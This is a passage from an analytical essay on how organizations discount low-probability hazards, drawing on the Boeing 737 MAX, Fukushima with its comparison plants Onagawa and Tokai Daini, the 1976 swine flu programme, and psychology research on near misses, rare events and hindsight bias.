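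The near-term risk was therefore much lower. If the 15.4 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there is one for about every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019, about seven months after the estimate. In that time 400 aircraft would fly for a combined total of about 230 years:

230 / 9,400 ≈ 2.5%

The FAA's figures implied roughly a one in 40 chance of another crash before the fix. Those odds make the decision to keep flying look less reckless than the figure of 15 crashes does. But each projected crash would kill about 190 people, so the expected toll was nearly five deaths in seven months. That was a lot for an industry that had lost one passenger in ten years of US flights.

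The calculation also depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about 22%. The FAA apparently had not seen Boeing's simulator result, but it had other reasons to doubt the assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They regained control after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

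Of these two crews, one had crashed and the other had needed help. Neither had seen the FAA's directive, so later crews were likely to do better, but expecting 99% of them to succeed was optimistic.

ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* quotes an FAA spokesman as saying that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. However, the assumption about pilots was not conservative. According to Marco News, Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

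### Why flights continued

FAA officials believed the directive would protect passengers until the software fix was ready. In November Boeing told American Airlines pilots the fix might take about six weeks. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee that pilots "are part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them. He also said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA would not tell the committee which of its senior officials had known about it.

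Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA later in 2019, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The FAA had decided by 7 November 2018 that Boeing must change the design.

Both organizations were also reassured by their findings that Boeing had complied with the rules. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not analysed false data from a single sensor in its failure assessment, or redone the assessment after the 2016 redesign. It concluded that neither omission broke any rule. In a February 2019 draft, FAA reviewers also found no violations. If these findings were correct, complying with the rules did not ensure that an aircraft was safe.

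Unlike TEPCO, the FAA took an interim precaution, but it was weak because it relied on the pilots' reactions. The FAA could have required simulator practice or stopped new deliveries without grounding the fleet. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes, increasing the fleet by about 60%. On 30 January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal but warned that this level of training might not be enough.

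The Ethiopian Airlines crash came nine days later, less than five months after the first. China, Britain and other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA announced on 12 March that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", which left the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop, as at Thiokol in 1986.

The FAA defended its response, telling Fox Business that it had issued the directive quickly and that investigators had worked overnight on satellite data after the second crash (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). On 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami how closely the two flight paths matched, along with evidence from the wreckage that MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

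### The 2020 law and the door-plug accident

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors. It also required simulator training for pilots. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits interference with their work. It also limits the FAA's ability to delegate certification of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions address most of what went wrong with MCAS.

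On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people aboard survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug for a repair and that four bolts were missing when it was closed again. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also criticized the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with the way it removed parts.

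The accident resulted from a manufacturing error, and the 2020 reforms dealt mainly with design approval, so it does not show that they failed. But Boeing had a documented warning about manufacturing too. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, wrote to the head of the 737 program that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He testified that when he suggested halting production, as the military would, the program head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

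After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The 2020 act had imposed no such direct check on production pressure. In September 2025, the FAA restored some of Boeing's authority to certify individual aircraft as safe to fly, which it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019. The FAA and Boeing were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. In October, the FAA raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

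## Warnings that were acted on

Investigators reconstructed the histories of the O-rings, the tsunami estimates and MCAS because people had died. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a warning that an organization ignored without harm, and few people write about precautions against a disaster that never happened. A fair comparison also needs warnings that organizations acted on, including some that proved false.

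### Onagawa

The Onagawa nuclear plant is about 80 kilometres from the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake, roughly half as far as Fukushima Daiichi. The two plants had the same type of reactor and the same regulator, according to The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014). The tsunami reached about 13 metres at Onagawa, but all three reactors there shut down safely.

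Tohoku Electric chose the height of its Onagawa nuclear plant site in the late 1960s. It searched old records, interviewed local people and estimated a tsunami of about 3 metres. It then built the plant at 14.8 metres.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. A Japanese newspaper profile, summarized in *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, credits Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer who pressed for 14.8 metres when colleagues thought 12 was enough. He had studied the Jogan tsunami of 869, according to AIChE's *Profits over Safety Culture at Fukushima, Explains Report* (2015). Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), who both work for Tohoku Electric, describe a more collective decision in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*. They write that the company already favoured about 15 metres when it convened nine experts in 1968. The experts warned that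 an earthquake further south, like those of 869 or 1611, might send a higher wave to the site than the well-known tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. The experts agreed that 15 metres would be enough.

The newspaper's and the company's accounts both give the tsunami of 869 as a reason for building at a high elevation, though a newspaper may prefer to credit a lone hero and a company a sound procedure.

The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site only about 0.8 metres above the water. If it had been built at 12 metres, it would have been about 2 metres below the water. The National Research Council reports that the site still lost four of its five outside power lines, and that flooding in a basement disabled two emergency generators.

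The extra height cost money, though neither account gives a sum. Including it in the original construction was probably far cheaper than adding it later. At Fukushima, by contrast, TEPCO cut 25 metres off a 35-metre bluff in 1967 to save construction costs and make equipment easier to bring in, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). By 2008, six reactors stood on the lowered ground.

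Tohoku Electric also had more reason to worry, because large tsunamis had struck its part of the coast within living memory. But nobody in the 1960s could have calculated the height the plant would need. The company's own estimate rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and to 13.6 metres in 2002, and the original allowance happened to cover both. Hirai died about 25 years before the tsunami, and if the tsunami had not come during the plant's life, the extra metres would have looked like waste.

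### Tokai Daini

The decision at Tokai Daini, a one-reactor plant south of Fukushima, is a closer comparison with TEPCO's because it came at the same time and drew on the same government assessment. In *福島原発事故刑事裁判の被害者意見陳述を終えて* (2019), Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for victims of the Fukushima accident, recounts it from trial testimony. Kaido is openly partisan, but the main witness on this point worked for Tokai's operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company.

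When TEPCO referred its tsunami estimate for more study in 2008, the Japan Atomic Power Company publicly went along. It used a smaller tsunami, estimated by Ibaraki Prefecture, for the regulator's recheck, but at the site it also prepared for the larger one. It raised the wall around the seawater pumps, waterproofed doors and built an embankment. A witness explained that the company could leave the assessment out for the time being but not for good, so it would do whatever work it could. The executive committee approved the plans without difficulty.

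The work raised the pump wall from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres, which was 0.5 metres above the old wall and 0.7 metres below the new one. Water still got into one pump pit and disabled one of the three emergency generators, according to Ibaraki Prefecture's *県内の原子力施設の被災状況とその後の対策*. The other two kept the reactor cool until outside power returned two days later. The main buildings, at 8 metres, were never in danger of flooding, but without the higher wall the plant might well have lost all three generators.

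In *Japan's 21st-century tsunami stones*, Kingston quotes Yotaro Hatamura, who led the Japanese cabinet's investigation, as crediting the outcome to people who had considered "the truly dangerous contingencies". His explanation seems fair, and it weakens Justice Kanno's defence of the state, because another operator on the same coast was already waterproofing its doors.

The Japan Atomic Power Company had much less work to do, however. Kaido quotes a TEPCO manager as saying that TEPCO would have gone ahead with its planned work if the estimate had stayed below 10 metres. Both companies were willing to pay for modest protection, but TEPCO balked when the estimate implied a large wall or a shutdown.

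The Tokai wall was also too low for the plant's current design tsunami, which is 17.1 metres according to Ibaraki Prefecture's *ワーキングチーム検証結果*. Power Technology puts the cost of the additional safety measures at about $1.6 billion. Tokai and Onagawa both escaped by less than a metre, a small margin given that experts' tsunami estimates for each site changed by more than ten metres.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

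In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, a public health specialist, told WNYC Studios that the virus turned out to be swine flu, the type scientists associated with the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, so it could pass between people, but nobody found it spreading outside the base.

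David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. New strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, many experts thought another was due, and most people under 50 had no immunity to this strain. Manufacturers had to start in the spring to have enough vaccine by autumn. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme.

More than 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine between 1 October and 16 December 1976. The government then stopped the vaccinations because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. The expected pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

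Government Executive's *Flu’s Fine Line* (2009) calls the government's reaction "overwrought", which is easier to say once no pandemic has arrived. If one in 20 of the extra cases was fatal, the vaccine killed about 20 people, or one in every 2 million who received it. Suppose that a pandemic would have killed one person in 1,000, a much lower toll than in 1918, and that the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. It would then have saved one in every 2,000 people vaccinated. Counting deaths alone, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above 1 in 1,000:

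(1 / 2,000,000) ÷ (1 / 2,000) = 1 / 1,000

The outbreak at Fort Dix probably justified odds that high. But the government had options between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing. Russell Alexander, one of its scientific advisers, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic was clearly under way. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the health department, found that he raised the idea so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered it. He told them "you should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body", but the government gave this warning little weight when it acted on the threat of a pandemic.

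Stockpiling the vaccine had a drawback, since influenza can spread across a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. The government took 11 weeks to vaccinate fewer than one American in five. Even so, in March it only had to decide whether to manufacture the vaccine, and it could have decided about injections later. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for deciding more than they had to, trusting theories based on little evidence, and not planning how they would reconsider. By autumn, the virus had gone months without spreading outside Fort Dix, which made a pandemic less likely, but no one had set a point at which that would change the plan. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they discuss a recommendation from Congress's auditors that such programmes have fixed points for formal review.

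The false alarm did further harm. The government had withheld stocks of influenza vaccine, and Joseph Califano recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg that, less than two weeks after becoming health secretary, he had to decide whether to release them.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

An organization that wants to miss fewer real hazards must usually accept more false alarms. Suppose it receives 1,000 warnings a year, of which 2 are real. Its reviewers catch 90% of the real ones and mistake 5% of the rest for real.

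| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers raise an alarm | 1.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Reviewers dismiss the warning | 0.2 | 948.1 | 948.3 |
| All warnings | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

The manager receives about 50 of these alarms a year, and fewer than 2 of them, or one in 29, are real. The reviewers are good at their job, but real hazards are so rare that 998 of the cases they review each year are harmless, and they mistakenly raise an alarm for 5% of those.

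A manager who dismissed every alarm would be right 96.5% of the time. After 20 alarms, about 49% of managers would not yet have seen a real one. They would have correctly learned that most alarms are false, and could easily get into the habit of ignoring them.

Asking for stronger proof reduces the number of alarms, but reviewers then miss more real hazards. If the reviewers passed only 1% of false warnings and 60% of real ones, the manager would see about 11 alarms a year, and one in nine would be real. But the organization would miss four real hazards every five years instead of one.

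It makes more sense to match the response to the odds. An alarm with a 3.5% chance of being real justifies any response that costs less than 3.5% of the harm it would prevent. If the harm is $1 billion, the manager can justify spending up to $35 million per alarm, which covers an investigation or a set of watertight doors but not a $200 million shutdown. Before anyone considers the shutdown, a second check can pick out the alarms that are more likely to be real. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, both checks will flag about four alarms a year, and 39% of those will be real. The second check will also miss some real hazards, which is a reason to put the cheaper protection in place before it begins.

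The table also shows why inquiries find negligence so easily. After a disaster, investigators look for the memo that described the hazard and the manager who set it aside, but they seldom count the 948 other warnings the organization rightly dismissed that year.

### Hindsight bias

Investigators also know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, 100 students read an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn the result. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred. All the students then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

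| Outcome | Estimate by students given no result | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a treaty | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a treaty | 12% | 27% |

Students thought every outcome was much more likely if they believed it had happened, although at most one group had read the true outcome. Some increase is reasonable, because an event happening is evidence that it was not very unlikely. But when Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the result, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability, because they did not realize how much it had changed their view.

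These outcomes had initial estimates of 12% to 34%, so the experiments did not measure how much a disaster inflates people's estimates of a 0.2% chance. A reader of an accident report therefore cannot correct for the inflation by halving an estimate. It is more useful to ask whether a criticism would still be fair if no harm had occurred.

Some criticisms would clearly hold even if no disaster had followed. Even if Challenger had landed safely, NASA's managers would have had no basis for their estimate of 1 in 100,000, and it would have been wrong to make Thiokol's engineers prove that the launch was unsafe. The British government did not finish acting on the lessons of Exercises Alice and Cygnus, which was a failure by its own standards whether or not a pandemic followed. Hallett's case for large investments in testing is less secure without the pandemic.

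The Japan Atomic Power Company acted on the same assessment before the tsunami, so the argument that TEPCO should have installed cheap interim protection does not depend on hindsight. Arguing that TEPCO should have shut the plant down or rushed to build a seawall relies heavily on it.

The FAA's decision not to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash is harder to judge. A reasonable regulator might have accepted a one in 40 chance of another crash for a few months while taking stronger precautions. But before the second crash, the FAA already had reason to doubt its assumption about pilots, on which those odds depended.

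## What the cases share and where they differ

A rubber seal, a tsunami, a virus and a piece of flight software have little in common technically, but the organizations that had to deal with them went wrong in similar ways. Six mechanisms account for most of it:

1. People read safe outcomes as proof of safety.
2. People who learn about a risk from experience give rare events too little weight.
3. Information about the hazard gets lost between parts of the organization.
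4. The burden of proof moves to those who object.
5. The cost of acting is certain and immediate, while the benefit is invisible.
6. The overseer depends on the organization it oversees.

Psychologists have tested the effects of safe outcomes and of rare events in experiments. Nearly all the evidence for the other mechanisms comes from studies of accidents, which can show how a mechanism worked in one organization but not how often the same mechanism operates without causing harm.

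### Safe outcomes as proof of safety

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed significantly lower. According to the journal's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the manager whose mission failed, yet participants thought the lucky one more deserving of promotion.

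In later studies, participants made the daily operating decisions in a simulated mission themselves and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, and people with such information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. People who read an alarming risk estimate in their organization's files can therefore stop worrying about it even though the estimate has not changed.

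Some relaxation after a safe outcome is reasonable, because a clean record is at least weak evidence that a risk is low. This reasoning doesn't apply to tosses of a fair coin, where past success doesn't predict future success. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* describes experiments in which people guessed coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The safest bet paid 25 cents whatever happened, and the boldest paid $8 for five correct guesses, which is also worth 25 cents on average. People who had guessed well so far made bolder bets.

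Near misses do not always reassure people. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates chose houses in imaginary villages over 400 rounds. Disasters occasionally struck, and participants could see which houses were damaged. They became slightly more likely to move away after their neighbours' houses were hit, and much more likely to after their own was.

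The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, the researchers call these "resilient" near misses and contrast them with "vulnerable" ones, in which disaster almost happened. People can easily see a row of blackened houses next door as a disaster that almost happened. An O-ring that burned partway through but held could be seen either way, and NASA's reviewers usually emphasized that it had held.

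Challenger is the best example of this mechanism. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a booster manager's explanation that erosion no longer counted as an anomaly because NASA "accepted and indeed expected" the risk of it. The review also cites a count of the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission, which fell as missions accumulated before Challenger and again before Columbia. The researchers who made the count thought staff had probably grown used to the problems rather than solved them. A few months before Columbia's last flight, NASA downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".

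Managers may be able to counteract the effect. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) found that suitable messages from an organization led business students and NASA staff to judge near misses more critically.

### Rare events and learning from experience

A large body of research on gambles has found that people tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read its odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people gave rare events too little weight when they had to discover the odds for themselves.

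In an experiment at the Technion, a university in Haifa, 100 students each answered three of six problems, and each problem was a choice between two options. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each click produced one outcome drawn at that option's odds. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

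| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading the odds | Chose it after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
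| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the direction of every difference was consistent with underweighting the rare outcome. Only the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. The choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a decision about a precaution. Most students who read the odds accepted the small certain loss, while most who had only clicked took the gamble.

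One cause was that the students clicked so few times. The median student drew 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button, and an outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Across all problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the choice about losing 32, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected then took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

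The same thing happens with floods. If 100 riverside plants each face a 0.2% yearly chance of flooding, about 92 will go 40 years without a flood, and their records will understate the risk. The few that do flood will have flooded more often than the odds imply, which is why the average across all the plants is still right.

The rare events in these experiments were much more likely than the ones in the disasters. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to a 20% chance as rare, and their rarest outcome was more than ten times as likely as the earthquake that concerned TEPCO. Fox and Hadar disputed the explanation, arguing that the students only appeared to underweight the rare outcome because they had seen so little of it. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue that this sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

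The dispute matters in practice because, if people discount a hazard only because they have seen too few cases, an engineer's written estimate should correct that. Some studies that Liang and colleagues review found that written odds made people with experience more careful, and others found the reverse. In their own experiments, the odds stayed on the screen throughout, yet participants made 48% of their choices in the two risky villages when those paid 25% less on average than the safe one. But participants stood to earn a bonus of only about $2.50, so some may have gambled out of boredom.

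The evidence for this mechanism in the disasters comes from two comparisons. Tohoku Electric prepared better than TEPCO, and South Korea prepared better than Britain. In each case, the better-prepared side had more experience of serious harm from the hazard. Both comparisons fit the experiments, but no document shows a planner giving a hazard too little weight for lack of such experience.

### Information lost between units

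The British sociologist Barry Turner asked how so many people could fail to see a disaster coming. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared public inquiries into three major disasters and found several common causes, including rigid beliefs within institutions, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outsiders.

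Barry Turner developed the idea of disaster incubation in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). According to *Disaster Incubation*, he coined the term there for the way disasters build up through a mixture of cognitive and social causes. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, describes the sequence. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions based on those beliefs. During an incubation period, events that conflict with the beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Disaster then forces people to see the problem, and a public inquiry turns it into one the organization knows how to handle.

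In British pandemic planning, influenza was a decoy in Turner's sense, a real and serious danger that drew attention away from the threat of a coronavirus. Turner's word "unnoticed" fits these cases less well, since in each one somebody had noticed the hazard and written it down. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains how the office that makes the decision can be unaware of a hazard that another office knows well.

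Warnings can get lost on the way up without anyone being dishonest. If a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each layer passes on the essential point 80% of the time, that point reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A second, independent route that was equally reliable would raise the chance to 65%. Thiokol's warning about the cold launch of January 1985 lost its mention of temperature in a single step, when 18 pages were condensed to one.

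The 737 MAX case shows most clearly how key information can fail to reach decision-makers. Boeing's chief project engineer and the FAA official who dealt with the flight manual both approved changes without knowing key facts about MCAS. At TEPCO, the warning reached the chairman and the president, so better reporting lines would not have helped.

### The burden of proof

No experiment supports this mechanism, but Sedlar and colleagues summarize a theory by Heimann (2005) of how it develops. The theory distinguishes two errors: going ahead with something dangerous and wasting resources on needless precautions. A new organization mostly fears the first, so it sets strict limits. Accidents are then rare, and managers see only the wasted resources. They relax the limits, and when nothing goes wrong they relax them again, until there is a major failure. NASA went through this cycle twice in 17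 years.

By that stage anyone who wants to stop has to justify the delay, and the standard of proof matters a great deal. Suppose a delay does one hundredth as much harm as a disaster and removes the danger. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If objectors have to show that a disaster is more likely than not, they will lose whenever the chance is between 1% and 50%. Almost all documented low-probability hazards that deserve action are in that range or below it.

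Lund's testimony about the Challenger teleconference is the clearest example of the reversed burden of proof, since he described it himself. The FAA also wanted proof of danger before it would ground the MAX, and TEPCO wanted it before it would protect its plant.

Organizations tend to continue what they are already doing unless someone can prove that they should stop. This can also happen with precautions, as it did with the American swine flu programme in 1976.

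### Certain costs and invisible benefits

Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness is the best quantitative evidence for this mechanism. The evidence from inside companies is weaker. *Bold or reckless?* found that participants saw employees who took a risk and failed as having more agency than employees who avoided it, which raised the failed risk-takers' expected chances of promotion. The study was about workplace risks in general, and people may judge a gamble with passengers' lives more harshly.

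Safety researchers usually call this mechanism production pressure. In one railway study that Sedlar and colleagues review, drivers had gradually come to interpret signals in a way that let trains move faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. In other studies, chemical plant operators broke procedures to meet rising targets, and firefighters skipped checks before entering damaged buildings. Each shortcut saved time immediately and made an accident more likely, but usually no accident followed.

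Boeing's agreement with Southwest Airlines made the cost of requiring simulator training unusually exact. The benefit would have been a prevented crash, which could not have been recorded in the company's accounts. British officials faced a similar choice when they moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union, because everyone would have noticed late exit plans, while gaps in pandemic planning were harder to see.

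### Overseers who depend on the overseen

Overseers need information and expertise, but the organizations they oversee often have most of both. Barkett and colleagues call the result the erosion of independent oversight and treat it as one of four mechanisms that recur in organizational failures. Their evidence for it comes mainly from the 737 MAX, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it occurs.

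A dependent overseer will find it especially hard to check a claim that a failure is unlikely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often calculate a system's risk by multiplying its parts' failure probabilities, and that accepting such figures from a part's manufacturer gives a false sense of control. If a seal and its backup each fail once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if whatever makes the first seal fail also makes the backup fail half the time, they fail together once in 200 uses. Someone who sees only the two 1-in-100 figures cannot tell which answer is right.

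The FAA relied on Boeing to do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing cited the good performance of MCAS on the KC-46 tanker as sufficient evidence, although the version on the MAX lacked important safeguards. Japan's nuclear regulator relied on TEPCO in much the same way.

Tokai and Onagawa had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, but their operators prepared for larger tsunamis than the regulator required. A weak regulator allows a company to discount a hazard but does not make it do so.

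### How general the mechanisms are

These disasters are famous, so the mechanisms might be peculiar to them. Sedlar and colleagues looked for a wider pattern by searching four databases for papers on the normalization of deviance in dangerous industries. They found 147 papers and kept 33. The excluded papers included four that dealt only with the space shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare, and the others covered oil and gas, aviation, railways, firefighting and several other fields.

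The reviewers sorted the explanations in these papers into seven components, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences. All seven appeared across the main industrial sectors. The review also describes how the components reinforce one another. People under pressure take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal starting point for the next shortcut.

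The review by Sedlar and colleagues shows that specialists in many industries recognize the pattern, but it can't establish how many hospitals and refineries have drifted in the same way and never had an accident. The reviewers searched for papers that used the idea, so it is unsurprising that the papers agree about it. Thirteen of the 33 were conceptual articles, and many of the others analysed accidents or malpractice claims. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined, which is more than it can support. Sedlar and colleagues call their own framework preliminary.

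### The cases against the mechanisms

In the table below, "strong" means that documents or testimony from the case show that the mechanism operated. "Weak" means that the evidence is indirect or mixed.

| Mechanism | Challenger | Fukushima Daiichi | UK pandemic planning | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outcomes as proof | Strong: burnt rings kept holding | Weak: no tsunami had tested the reactors | Moderate: a mild pandemic in 2009 reassured officials | Moderate: Boeing cited the tanker's record |
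| Rare events underweighted | Weak: hard to separate from the row above | Weak: inferred from Onagawa | Weak: inferred from South Korea | None found: a crash had just happened |
| Information lost | Strong: the launch director never heard of the 53°F limit | Weak: top managers knew | Strong: ministers did not receive the Alice report | Strong: the FAA did not receive the simulator result |
| Burden of proof moved | Strong: Lund's testimony | Strong: protection waited for confirmation | Weak: few people objected | Strong: the FAA saw no basis for grounding |
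| Certain cost, invisible benefit | Moderate: pressure from the schedule and a customer | Moderate: TEPCO's motives are in dispute | Strong: staff moved to more urgent work | Strong: the Southwest discount |
| Dependent overseer | Weak: NASA largely oversaw itself | Strong: the regulator accepted TEPCO's answer | Weak: advisers kept to the department's questions | Strong: Boeing employees did the FAA's checking |

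The underweighting of rare events has some of the best experimental support but the weakest support in the cases, while the burden of proof has strong support in the cases and weak experimental support. The difference is probably due to what people write down. Engineers and managers argue about proof in meetings and memos, which leave records that investigators can read. Someone who thinks a tsunami is unlikely because he has never seen one is unlikely to give that reason in a memo.

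The mechanisms also overlap. A manager who takes 24 safe flights as proof of safety will naturally demand proof of danger from anyone who objects, and will see any delay as waste. The number of strong entries in a column is therefore not a measure of how badly an organization behaved.

### Where the cases differ

Boeing and TEPCO had shareholders, while NASA and the British government did not, so an organization can discount a hazard without a profit motive. Ownership did affect who would pay for a disaster. TEPCO could leave much of the cost of a meltdown to the state. A government can't pass on its losses that way, but its ministers can leave office before the losses occur.

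The warnings differed in precision. Boisjoly had no figure for the danger to Challenger, which weakened his case on the night. TEPCO had a wave height to the nearest millimetre and the FAA had an estimate of 15 crashes, but neither number was enough. TEPCO could argue about the assumptions behind its figure, and the FAA had no agreed level at which it would ground the aircraft. A number seems to help most when an organization has decided in advance what it will do if the number is high.

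The time available to decide ranged from one evening to several years. Thiokol's managers had to give an answer before a launch, so whoever had the burden of proof was almost certain to lose. TEPCO and the British government had years and never had to choose at any particular moment, so they could keep postponing the work without formally rejecting it. The FAA had about 14 weeks between its estimate and the second crash. NASA had both problems. It put off a new joint for more than eight years, then had a few hours to consider the cold.

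Only Boeing was racing a direct competitor, which explains much of the hurry over the MAX. TEPCO faced little competition in its region, and NASA was the only American organization launching astronauts. Organizations can therefore discount hazards without competition, though competition can plausibly make the problem worse, because a company that stops alone loses customers to one that continues. One case out of four is too few to show how much difference competition makes.

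### Normal accidents and high reliability

All six mechanisms suggest that a better-run organization could have avoided the disaster. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

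Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979 after a relief valve stuck open. Barkett and colleagues write that the operators faced confusing and partly contradictory instrument readings and acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. Their training had covered the faults designers expected, but not this combination. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents would be inevitable and catastrophic.

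Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They spent time with air traffic controllers, the crews of American aircraft carriers and the staff of a nuclear plant, all of whom ran complex and tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. The researchers called these groups high-reliability organizations and attributed their safety records to habits such as treating small faults as warnings, training constantly, keeping backups for people as well as equipment, and letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank.

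This research has the opposite selection bias to a list of disasters. The researchers chose organizations with good records, some of which may have been lucky.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He meant this as a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces cared a great deal about the safety of these weapons, could afford backups and had disciplined staff, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental nuclear war.

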